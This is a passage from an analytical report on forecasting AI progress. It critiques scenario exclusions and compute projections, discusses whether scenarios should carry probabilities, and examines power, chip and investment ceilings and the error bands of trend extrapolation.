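**No automated research and no scalable alignment.** Scalable alignment is a method that makes AI systems share their developers' goals even when people can no longer check the systems' work. The Centre argues that such a method matters less if AI doesn't learn to automate research, because AI systems are then less likely to become highly capable. This is a reason to merge the futures that have the method with those that lack it. Instead, among futures without automated research, the Centre's code keeps only those with scalable alignment. It therefore excludes the situation when the Centre published its study, which had neither.

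The Centre excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, unless there is an international agreement. It defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of China, so the two outcomes conflict. With an agreement, the front-runner could be an international consortium, which explains the exception.

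However, the Centre describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year when explaining this exclusion. Under that definition the two outcomes are compatible, so there would be no reason to exclude the combination. The explanation is probably a slip, since the exclusion makes sense under the original definition. But even then, it rules out a coherent future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone. The best American developer would be behind, so its lead would be less than a year. If there is no agreement, none of the remaining combinations describes this case.

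The Centre says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it lacks policy relevance, "not because it is unlikely". Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the Centre counts one as powerful if its developer used more than 10^27 FLOP to train it. Leaving out this combination is fair for a set meant to provoke discussion, but it excludes a good outcome that could well happen.

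The code also contradicts the wording. It removes combinations of powerful open-weight models and *inadequate* safeguards, where misuse is most likely. The Centre evidently meant to keep such cases, because in one of its published endings, Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective breaks an open-weight model's safeguards and hackers then use uncensored versions for a wave of cyberattacks. Swapping the code would not fully solve the problem, because the safeguards factor covers only closed models and tools for biological design, and doesn't record whether anyone misuses an open model.

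The Centre considers an escalating race between governments unrealistic without automated research, because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. But its definition of such a race requires only that both governments launch big projects to win, for instance by investing more than $10 billion. Governments often spend that much on technologies they only expect to matter. In the Centre's own Arms Race scenario, the government's effort comes first, and a state-backed training run then produces a leap in automated research in 2027. Excluding this combination removes the futures in which such an effort fails, and public money could pay for a great deal of compute with disappointing results.

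The effect of all four can be worked out by multiplication. Automated research, alignment and the government race have eight combinations, of which five survive. The front-runner exclusion leaves seven of the eight combinations of its three factors, and the open-weight exclusion leaves three of four. The remaining factor, useful agents, can still take either value:

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of 512 combinations

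The exclusions about alignment and open-weight models are based on relevance. Without them, 6 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 336 combinations would remain. Judgements about plausibility therefore removed 176 combinations, about a third of the total, and judgements about relevance removed another 126.

The exclusions also removed a larger share of the combinations without automated research, which make up half of the original 512 but only 42 of the surviving 210. This leaves less variety among the slow futures, which a lower bound on AI progress would have to be based on, but it doesn't make a slowdown any less likely.

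The staff then grouped similar combinations to reduce the list to about ten storylines. For example, they treated automated research, a narrow American lead and no international agreement as one typical situation, and asked whether changing the other factors would matter for policy. Twenty-four of the 210 combinations fit that situation. Grouping makes the list manageable for readers, but each storyline only illustrates its group, and the most extreme combinations in the group may differ considerably from it.

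### The Centre's compute paths

The Centre for Future Generations also estimates the training compute of each year's largest run. It starts from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, the estimate for xAI's Grok 3, and assigns each scenario a yearly growth factor between 2.5 and 3.5. It also assigns a damping rate between 0.7 and 0.9, because communication delays and limits on power, chips and data should gradually slow growth.

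The Centre calls the damping "a decrease in growth rate over years", which leaves open how to apply it. Most literally, each year's growth factor is the previous year's multiplied by the damping rate. Take-off would then grow 3.5-fold in 2025, 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15-fold in 2026, and so on. For a run n years after 2024:

training compute = 4.6 × 10^26 × growth^n × damping^(n(n − 1)/2)

Another possibility is that only the increase shrinks. Growing 3.5-fold means adding 250%, so the next year would add 225%, which is 3.25-fold growth. Here growth slows but compute never falls. The table compares the two versions.

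| Scenario | First-year growth | Damping | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 if only the increase shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 9.8 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 5.0 × 10^28 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 4.3 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
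| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 5.1 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 2.9 × 10^29 |

These are the base paths. The Centre also adjusts some endings for events in the story, such as an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts chip supply.

Judging by the stories, the literal version seems the most likely, though the evidence for it is thin. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the largest models in the Plateau scenario use well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. That rules out the version with damping from the first year, in which Plateau would peak just below 10^27. In one of the Plateau endings, nobody trains a new large model in 2028, the year the literal version starts to shrink.

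The choice affects the lower end of the range much more than the upper end. Plateau's 2030 figure differs 20-fold between the two versions, while Take-off's differs less than twofold. The literal version also makes the lower end hard to believe, because the largest training run of 2030 would be about the size of Grok 3's. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed that run in about nine days. Developers could lose interest in larger models, but they would almost have to give up training to keep every run in the world that small five years later.

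At the upper end, Take-off exceeds the ceiling the Centre cites, which is Epoch AI's estimate that training runs of up to 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030. If the increase alone shrinks, Diplomacy and Arms Race exceed it too. The Centre notes that the ceiling applies to models trained from scratch and that further training of an existing model could exceed it. The paths therefore don't flatly contradict the estimate, but the 10^29 figure doesn't limit them in practice.

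The stories don't always match the paths either. In Take-off, the leading models have used more than 10^29 FLOP by the summer of 2028, but even 3.5-fold growth with no damping would give only 6.9 × 10^28 that year. In Plateau, one company starts a run in 2027 with five times the compute of any earlier public model, which would be over 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The path gives half that for 2027. Someone planning from the stories would therefore prepare for larger training runs than someone planning from the paths.

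Most of the spread between the paths comes from the damping. By 2030, the different growth factors alone would make Take-off 7.5 times as high as Plateau, and the different damping rates add a further factor of 43. Without damping, even Plateau would reach 1.1 × 10^29. The Centre cites no data for the damping rates and says it chose them to mirror each story, so the range of outcomes mainly reflects how it imagined each scenario.

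The growth factors have a firmer basis but are low. The Centre used *AI 2027* as a guide, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Even Take-off starts below 3.7-fold, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the long-run trend in training compute, so none of the five base paths continues that trend for a single year. A set of bounds should include at least one path on which the trend continues until something stops it. The Centre may still be right to expect a slowdown, since growth at the trend's central rate of 4.1-fold a year would pass the 10^29 ceiling in about four years.

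### The argument over probabilities

None of the three organisations says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve uncertainty this deep. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but preferred readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The OECD also cites uncertainty, and the experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress.

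Assigning probabilities to scenarios also poses technical problems. The British scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, because the future may mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. They also assume that the British government introduces no new policies, which the Office calls implausible. If the Centre's 210 surviving combinations covered every possible future, their average probability would be below 0.5%, and a story that added named events and dates to one of them would be less likely still. Publishing such low probabilities could lead readers to dismiss every scenario.

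Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite this precedent in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and recommend that AI planners do the same, looking for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* applies a similar idea. It proposes twenty policies meant to be robust across its five scenarios, so planners would not need to know how likely each scenario is.

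Many policies work in only some scenarios. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage in a take-off, but would be useless otherwise. On average it pays for itself if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. A government that refuses to estimate that chance still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and either choice implies a view about whether the chance is high enough. A rough estimate can be sufficient. If the government puts the chance at 10% to 40%, the safeguard is worth buying, but if the range is 1% to 20%, it needs more evidence or a cheaper safeguard.

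Scenario authors already make probability judgements. When they call a combination implausible, they give it a low probability without saying how low. Salo and colleagues showed that several small exclusions can add up to a substantial risk.

If a scenario set has no probabilities, its users will supply their own. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios for its planning, and the Government Office for Science presents this as a model for others. The department assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may be a reasonable way to prepare for the hardest cases, but it excludes both scenarios in which progress slows without giving a probability estimate that others could challenge.

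Other readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Two of the OECD's four classes involve progress stalling or slowing, which would suggest a 50% chance of that outcome. Two of the five scenarios in the British update do, which would suggest 40%. The *International AI Safety Report* combines a slowdown and a plateau in one of its three scenarios, which would suggest 33%. These differences come only from how each report divides up the possibilities.

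Sarma and colleagues also support part of this case. They advise against debating precise probabilities, but argue that trends in compute and investment help predict the near future. They want forecasts to be conditional, showing how the outlook changes with different policies or levels of investment. Conditional forecasts would deal with one of the technical obstacles, since the British government could ask how likely a take-off would be if it introduced no new policies.

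Some organisations do publish estimates. The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, has three projections for the next three years, in which AI progress plateaus, continues at its current pace or accelerates. It includes probability assessments and invites comments on them. The AI Futures Project publishes median dates for milestones and tentatively plans to revise them every quarter. One milestone is when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. Such a large revision shows how unreliable a single date can be. But readers can also see from it which way the evidence is moving, which they can't see from a scenario set without probabilities.

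The best compromise seems to be to give each broad class a range of probabilities and the detailed stories none. The OECD's four classes would suit this well, because AI progress by 2030 should fall into only one of them. If the evidence can't discount any class, each must have some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, no class can have a probability above 85%. Published ranges could also change as evidence arrives. AI systems have improved greatly since October 2025, so a class in which they stay at roughly their October 2025 level until 2030 should by now have lost nearly all its probability.

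## Bounds from power, chips, money and time

Some of the Centre for Future Generations' paths exceed Epoch AI's ceiling of 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI derived that ceiling by identifying what a training run needs and estimating how much of it could exist by 2030.

Bounds of this kind may be the best approach when records are short. Four years of chip sales are a poor guide to sales in 2035, but a factory that makes chips in 2030 has to be under construction well before then, and analysts can count such projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) puts the wait at one to two years for a large data centre, two to three for a very large power plant and four to five for an advanced chip factory. xAI built its Colossus data centre faster, in 122 days, but few people expect a chip factory to be built that quickly. A ceiling based on current projects should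 therefore be fairly firm for two or three years and looser after that.

### Four limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030.

| Input | What one run could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
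| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | Up to about nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler number formats to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times Meta's power, or roughly 6 GW.

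Epoch AI expected American data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and other uses to take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. One training run could get about 26% of that, or 8 GW. Because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, it is sensitive to the assumption that total capacity grows 15% a year. At 10% a year, AI would get about 11 GW, and at 20% nearly 60 GW.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited chip production. Epoch AI expected production to grow 30% to 100% a year. The estimate for data has the widest range because nobody knows how much a model can learn from images and video compared with text.

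Communication delay matters because training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data in parallel, then exchange results before starting the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size the further reduction is small. A run therefore has a minimum duration that grows with its size, so a run that must finish within nine months has a maximum size.

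A run needs all four inputs at once, so the lowest limit binds. When the limits are uncertain, the lowest tends to be lower than any single estimate suggests. If power and chips each have a 50% chance of allowing a certain run, and the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 34%. In its model, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data centre power and chip production, since investors who pay for one are likely to pay for the other.

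Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first constraint. This estimate is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range for linked sites. The top of that range is ten times higher, so a figure nearer 2 × 10^30 is more suitable as an upper bound.

Power may also be the easiest limit to raise. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers had to pay for all the new power stations, electricity in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. The United States added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Grid connections could still cause delays because new transmission lines take about ten years to complete.

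### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolated the trend to training runs of about 10^29 FLOP in 2030, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It estimated that such a run would need about 10 GW, more than the 2024 estimate for a run twice the size. Much of the difference arises because the 2024 estimate assumed that longer runs would cut the power needed by a factor of three, whereas Epoch AI no longer expected runs to keep getting longer. Without that reduction, the 2024 method gives about 8 GW for 10^29 FLOP. In a study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

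The expected supply of power rose too. By May 2025, Epoch AI was citing projections of around 50 GW for AI in the United States in 2030, whereas a year earlier it had estimated 30 GW. Its 2024 analysis assumed that a company could put 80% of its compute into training, but the evidence in its later report, *AI in 2030*, suggested that 60% to 80% was going to inference.

By then, Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty. Its essay on lead times argued that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing its returns. Investors who wait for those returns before funding the next increase would scale up more slowly. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but waiting for returns would delay that until about 2035.

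The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's latest estimate is 3-fold. The essay's argument may still hold for larger projects, because the longest waits are for new chip factories.

### The longest run worth doing

A developer with a deadline can start training early and run for longer, or wait for better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g, so that after t years the same money buys e^(gt) times as much effective compute. A run of L years has to use the technology available when it starts, L years before the deadline:

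effective compute by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer loses more by using older technology than they gain from the extra time. The best length depends on what improves while the developer waits.

| What improves | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |
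| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |

With newer growth rates of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, Epoch AI gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. This result is sensitive to the rate of software progress, which is disputed. It would be 11.5 months with the 2.1-fold estimate and 5.7 months with the 6-fold estimate.

The formula shows which runs make sense, but a government or company that cared only about the size of the run could exceed this limit. A run of twice the ideal length, about 17 months, would deliver 26% less effective compute but about 60% more raw operations, because chips improve more slowly than algorithms.

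Training runs of leading models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 4.8 ÷ 1.4 = 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, unless developers added hardware faster. If the trend continued, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that runs have already settled at about two months. If so, the slowdown may have begun, but developers could still get a one-time fourfold increase in compute by training for longer.

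### The share of chips one run can take

The 26% share in the 2024 analysis (range 16% to 40%) was based on Google, which owned roughly a third of the world's AI chips and, Epoch AI assumed, could use 80% of them for training. Actual runs have used a much smaller share. *AI in 2030* puts a leading run at about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, as the company had about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and probably used less than a quarter of that for a final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that this was also true at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

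Runs thus use roughly a tenth of what they could, and this gap can close quickly. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and runs stay the same length, a run's share of the chips doubles each year.

| Years after 2025 | Training compute (2025 = 1) | Chip stock (2025 = 1) | Share of chips used by the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5% |
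| 2 | 25 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 125 | 16 | 20% |
| 4 | 625 | 39 | 40% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 98 | 80% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 244 | 160% |

The run's share of the chip stock passes 26% in about three and a half years, or early 2029, and reaches 100% about two years later. From then on, the run can grow only as fast as the stock. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year instead, the run reaches 26% around 2031. Making runs four times longer would delay the slowdown by two years in the first case and nearly three and a half in the second. It's therefore hard to see how 5-fold growth could continue beyond the mid-2030s, and it could well end before 2030.

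The leading developers still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic might raise their shares rapidly for a few years, after which continued scaling "would require an economic transformation".

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) uses the same two quantities, the chip stock and one company's share of it, for the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and the total chip area produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by packaging and memory. Together these would increase the world's stock about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The leading company's share would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

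Dean then estimated the compute used in each training run. In the run from July 2025 to February 2026, for example, the leader has 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of that share, about 650,000, for training. At 30% of peak speed, they perform 4 × 10^27 operations in eight months. The next run, which ends in March 2027, reaches 2 × 10^28 operations.

After that, the runs stop growing. Two more rounds of training in 2027 add only about 10^28 FLOP each, although the company has more chips than ever. It has begun to automate its research and prefers to spend compute on experiments. By the end of the year, experiments use 35% of its compute and training uses 20%. No single run uses more than about 5% of the world's AI compute, so none of the ceilings limits its size. In this scenario, AI progress is fastest when training runs level off, so a limit on the largest run is not necessarily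 a limit on progress. Dean considers the chip production figures an informed forecast, but the figures for how the company uses its chips only a best guess.

### How many models will pass 10^26 FLOP

Some regulations apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so governments need to know how many such models there will be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for this number. It counts only notable models and treats later versions of the same base model as one model.

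| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop expanding. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the aggressive one, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and many developers build large models.

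Epoch AI checked these combinations against ceilings. Its first drafts had clusters of $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but training all the models would have taken too much power, so it reduced both figures. The reduced aggressive scenario still needs about 700 GW for training alone, seven times what Epoch AI expected all the world's AI to use in 2030. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely, which seems too optimistic given how long power stations take to build.

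Cutting the investment further would change the number of models above 10^26 FLOP less than one might expect, because by 2030 that threshold is far below the largest runs in all three scenarios. The number depends more on how many models developers release and how they divide compute among them. Physical limits constrain the size of the largest model much more tightly than the number of models above the threshold.

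Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from total compute instead. They assumed it would grow 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of Dean's 3.4-fold and a historical 6.3-fold, with Dean's rate given three times the weight. They then assigned 30% to 40% of the compute to training and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

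Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2027 is 47, with a 90% interval of 27 to 81. Epoch AI's median for about the same date is 80, near the top of that interval. The two forecasts aren't independent, since both use Epoch AI's database. When Kumar and Manning applied their model to 2020–2023, every observed count fell within their intervals, but they had used those years to fit the model. Some of their inputs rest on only six yearly values.

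### What can move a ceiling

More spending can raise a limit, as the higher power projections show, and so can a technical change. Linking several sites raises the top of the power range from 5 GW to 45 GW, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Even long distances between sites would allow very large training runs. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, exchanging results would take at least 110 milliseconds per step, which allows up to 240 million steps in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

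Forecasters have underestimated how far limits can move. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and researchers to turn to other approaches, but training compute for leading models kept growing nearly fivefold a year. CSET was right that growth at that rate can't last, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when it will end.

Ceilings also provide no lower bound, because developers can always train smaller models than power and chips allow. The closest thing to a lower bound is the hardware already under construction, which Epoch AI used for its conservative scenario. That bound holds only if the owners finish building the hardware and use the chips for training even when users are short of compute.

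### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that money would be the limit. From GPT-4's training system in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for 2026, computing power grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of this came from higher spending, because computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. If computing power kept growing at that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought investors would refuse to fund without a transformative commercial success.

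If spending levels off, growth in training compute falls to 1.4-fold a year. Compute would rise about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov also expected text to run out sooner than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, but many newer models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov estimated that the sparsest of these might need 240 tokens per active parameter, which makes the largest efficient run twelve times smaller for a fixed amount of data. This would lower the bottom of Epoch AI's data range from 6 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, below the bottom of the power range. Data could then limit training before power does, unless developers can repeat their data many times or train on text written by AI systems.

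A commenter who used the same factors as Dean's forecast replied that growth would slow less. Even without rising investment, factories would produce perhaps 1.3 times as much chip area each year and chips would improve 1.2-fold, giving 1.56-fold annual growth. Part of the difference is that chipmakers might cut their profit margins when demand weakens. Nesov answered that such a cut would happen only once and save about three of the 22 years. At 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would still take 17 years, so growth would slow even on the commenter's figures.

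The date of the slowdown is easier to dispute than the slowdown itself. The 2028 system would cost $140 billion, or $35 billion a year over four years. Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, so the cost of that system no longer looks borderline. The $770 billion system would cost about $190 billion a year over the same period. One developer could afford that by the end of 2028 if its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year and half of it went to that system. The date depends more on whether investors and customers will pay for two more years of such growth than on any limit on power or chips.

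## Bounds from extrapolating short records

Extrapolating past growth with an error band gives both an upper and a lower bound, whereas ceilings on power, chips and money give only an upper bound and leave a wide range of outcomes below it. Forecasters can also test extrapolation on older technologies, whose outcomes are known.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran the most useful test of this kind. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they used only the six years of data before a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

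Many of the records had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test a forecasting method. Farmer and Lafond assumed that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own speed and noise, which let them pool thousands of forecast errors. They argue that such a method is a useful check on expert opinion, whose accuracy is hard to assess. For instance, experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

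### Two ways to continue a trend

Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the usual way to extrapolate it is to fit a line and extend it. Each year's value is then the line plus some noise:

log of value in year t = starting level + growth rate × t + noise in year t

Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, in which each year's value builds on the previous one:

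log of value this year = log of value last year + growth rate + this year's shock

Suppose a chip shortage leaves the world's computing power 20% below its trend. If computing power follows a fixed trend line, its expected value next year is back on that line. If it follows a random walk, it resumes its usual growth from the lower level and stays 20% behind unless a later shock makes up the loss. Shocks therefore accumulate in a random walk, and a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes, even if the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly.

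Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years, although their records were too short for standard statistical tests to settle which model is right. For AI, the right model probably depends on the quantity being forecast. A delay in opening a chip factory lowers the stock of chips for years, but an error in estimating one AI system's training compute doesn't affect the figure for the next system.

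A fixed trend line can make a short record look very precise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits one to Epoch AI's data on 47 leading models from 2010 to 2024 and finds that training compute doubled every 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. Over four years, that interval implies growth of 420-fold to 680-fold. But it covers only uncertainty in the average past growth rate, not future shocks or a change in the trend, so it does not bound training compute in 2030.

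### The error formula

Suppose an analyst has m past yearly changes and wants to forecast t years ahead. The estimated growth rate is the average of the past changes. On a logarithmic scale, those changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first:

estimated growth rate = (log of last value − log of first value) ÷ m

Only the two end points affect the estimate, so an unusual first or last year goes straight into the forecast. The analyst then adds t years of growth at this rate to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

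error = t × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + sum of the next t shocks

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying an error by t multiplies its variance by t², so the mistake in the growth rate contributes K² × t²/m. Each future shock contributes K², or K² × t in total. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts simply add:

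expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The analyst doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore measure errors in multiples of the estimated K, which gives:

normalised squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The t²/m comes from using a slightly wrong growth rate, which adds to the error every year. This term is larger than t when the forecast period is longer than the record. The fraction in front allows for the chance that a short record was unusually calm, which would make the estimated noise too small.

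For a four-year forecast from 20 past changes, the future shocks contribute 4, the growth rate contributes 0.8, and the fraction adds 12% to the total. With five past changes, the growth rate contributes 3.2 and the fraction doubles the total. With three or fewer changes, the expected squared error is not finite.

### An illustration with growth of 5 times a year

Take an imaginary quantity that has grown 5-fold a year, with yearly noise of 0.3 in natural logarithms. In about two thirds of years, its growth would be between 3.7-fold and 6.7-fold. The central forecast for four years ahead is 5^4 = 625 times the present value. The 95% band around it is:

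factor each way = e^(c × K × √(t + t²/m))

Here c comes from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use when they estimate the noise from a small sample. For 20 past changes c is 2.09, and for five it is 2.78, compared with 1.96 if the noise were known.

| Past yearly changes | AI record of about this length | 95% band, factor each way | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 4 | 160 to 2,500 |
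| 14 | Training compute | 4.3 | 140 to 2,700 |
| 7 | Time horizon | 6 | 100 to 3,900 |
| 5 | AI chip stock, at most | 9 | 67 to 5,800 |
| 3 | Anthropic's compute spending | 52 | 12 to 32,000 |

Every row uses the same growth rate and noise, so the bands differ only because of the length of the record. The band widens moderately as the record shrinks from 20 changes to seven, but very fast below five. With two changes, the number of full years of AI revenue growth Todd had, the factor would be over 500,000 and the band would be too wide to rule out any outcome of interest.

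Quarterly figures help only by improving the estimate of the noise. Five years of quarterly data contain 20 changes instead of five, which would narrow the band from a factor of 9 to about 5 if the quarterly shocks are independent. They don't improve the estimate of the growth rate, because that still depends on the first and last values and the time between them. Even daily data for the same five years would leave a factor of almost 5.

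### How well the formula matched the past

With six years of data behind each forecast, Farmer and Lafond could make 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlation between successive shocks. If bad years tend to follow bad years, the shocks cancel out less often and the errors grow. They added a parameter for this correlation, which is 0 when shocks are independent, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. In the illustration, that value would widen the band from 4 to about 6 with 20 past changes, from 6 to 10 with seven, and from 9 to 17 with five. The adjusted formula is only approximate for records this short.

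The value of 0.63 may be partly a correction for other problems. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the correlation directly from the individual records, they got a weighted average of 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Some of the remaining error could come from changes in trend, which they left in the data and did not model separately. The correction still makes the bands more realistic, but nobody knows whether AI needs the same one.

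The tests support using a long record. Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes from four to 16, roughly as expected if growth rates stay constant. But even a long record can leave a lot of uncertainty. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, yet the method gave a 5% chance that they would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

Errors would probably be larger for AI than for most of these technologies, because faster-improving technologies were also noisier. Transistors, memory chips and hard disks became 36% to 44% cheaper each year, with noise of 0.24 to 0.38, so the 0.3 in the illustration is typical of computer hardware. DNA sequencing became 57% cheaper each year, with noise of 0.83. Growth of 5-fold a year is nearly twice as fast as DNA sequencing's improvement on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating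 noise to speed, and extending them to 5-fold growth gives noise of about 0.7 or 1.2. With noise of 0.7 and seven past changes, the four-year band would be a factor of about 70 each way instead of 6.

Extending those curves so far beyond the data is risky, and most of the 53 technologies were chemicals. AI's own records are too short to give a good alternative. The three growth rates in Todd's revenue figures have a standard deviation of 0.46, but each is higher than the one before, so the spread looks more like acceleration than noise.

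Farmer and Lafond forecast costs, whereas most AI records measure quantities, such as chips, operations or tokens. Their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Engineers can keep cutting a price by a few per cent more easily than a company can keep doubling its spending. All 53 technologies in their sample had also improved significantly over their full records, which a forecaster couldn't have known halfway through. Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

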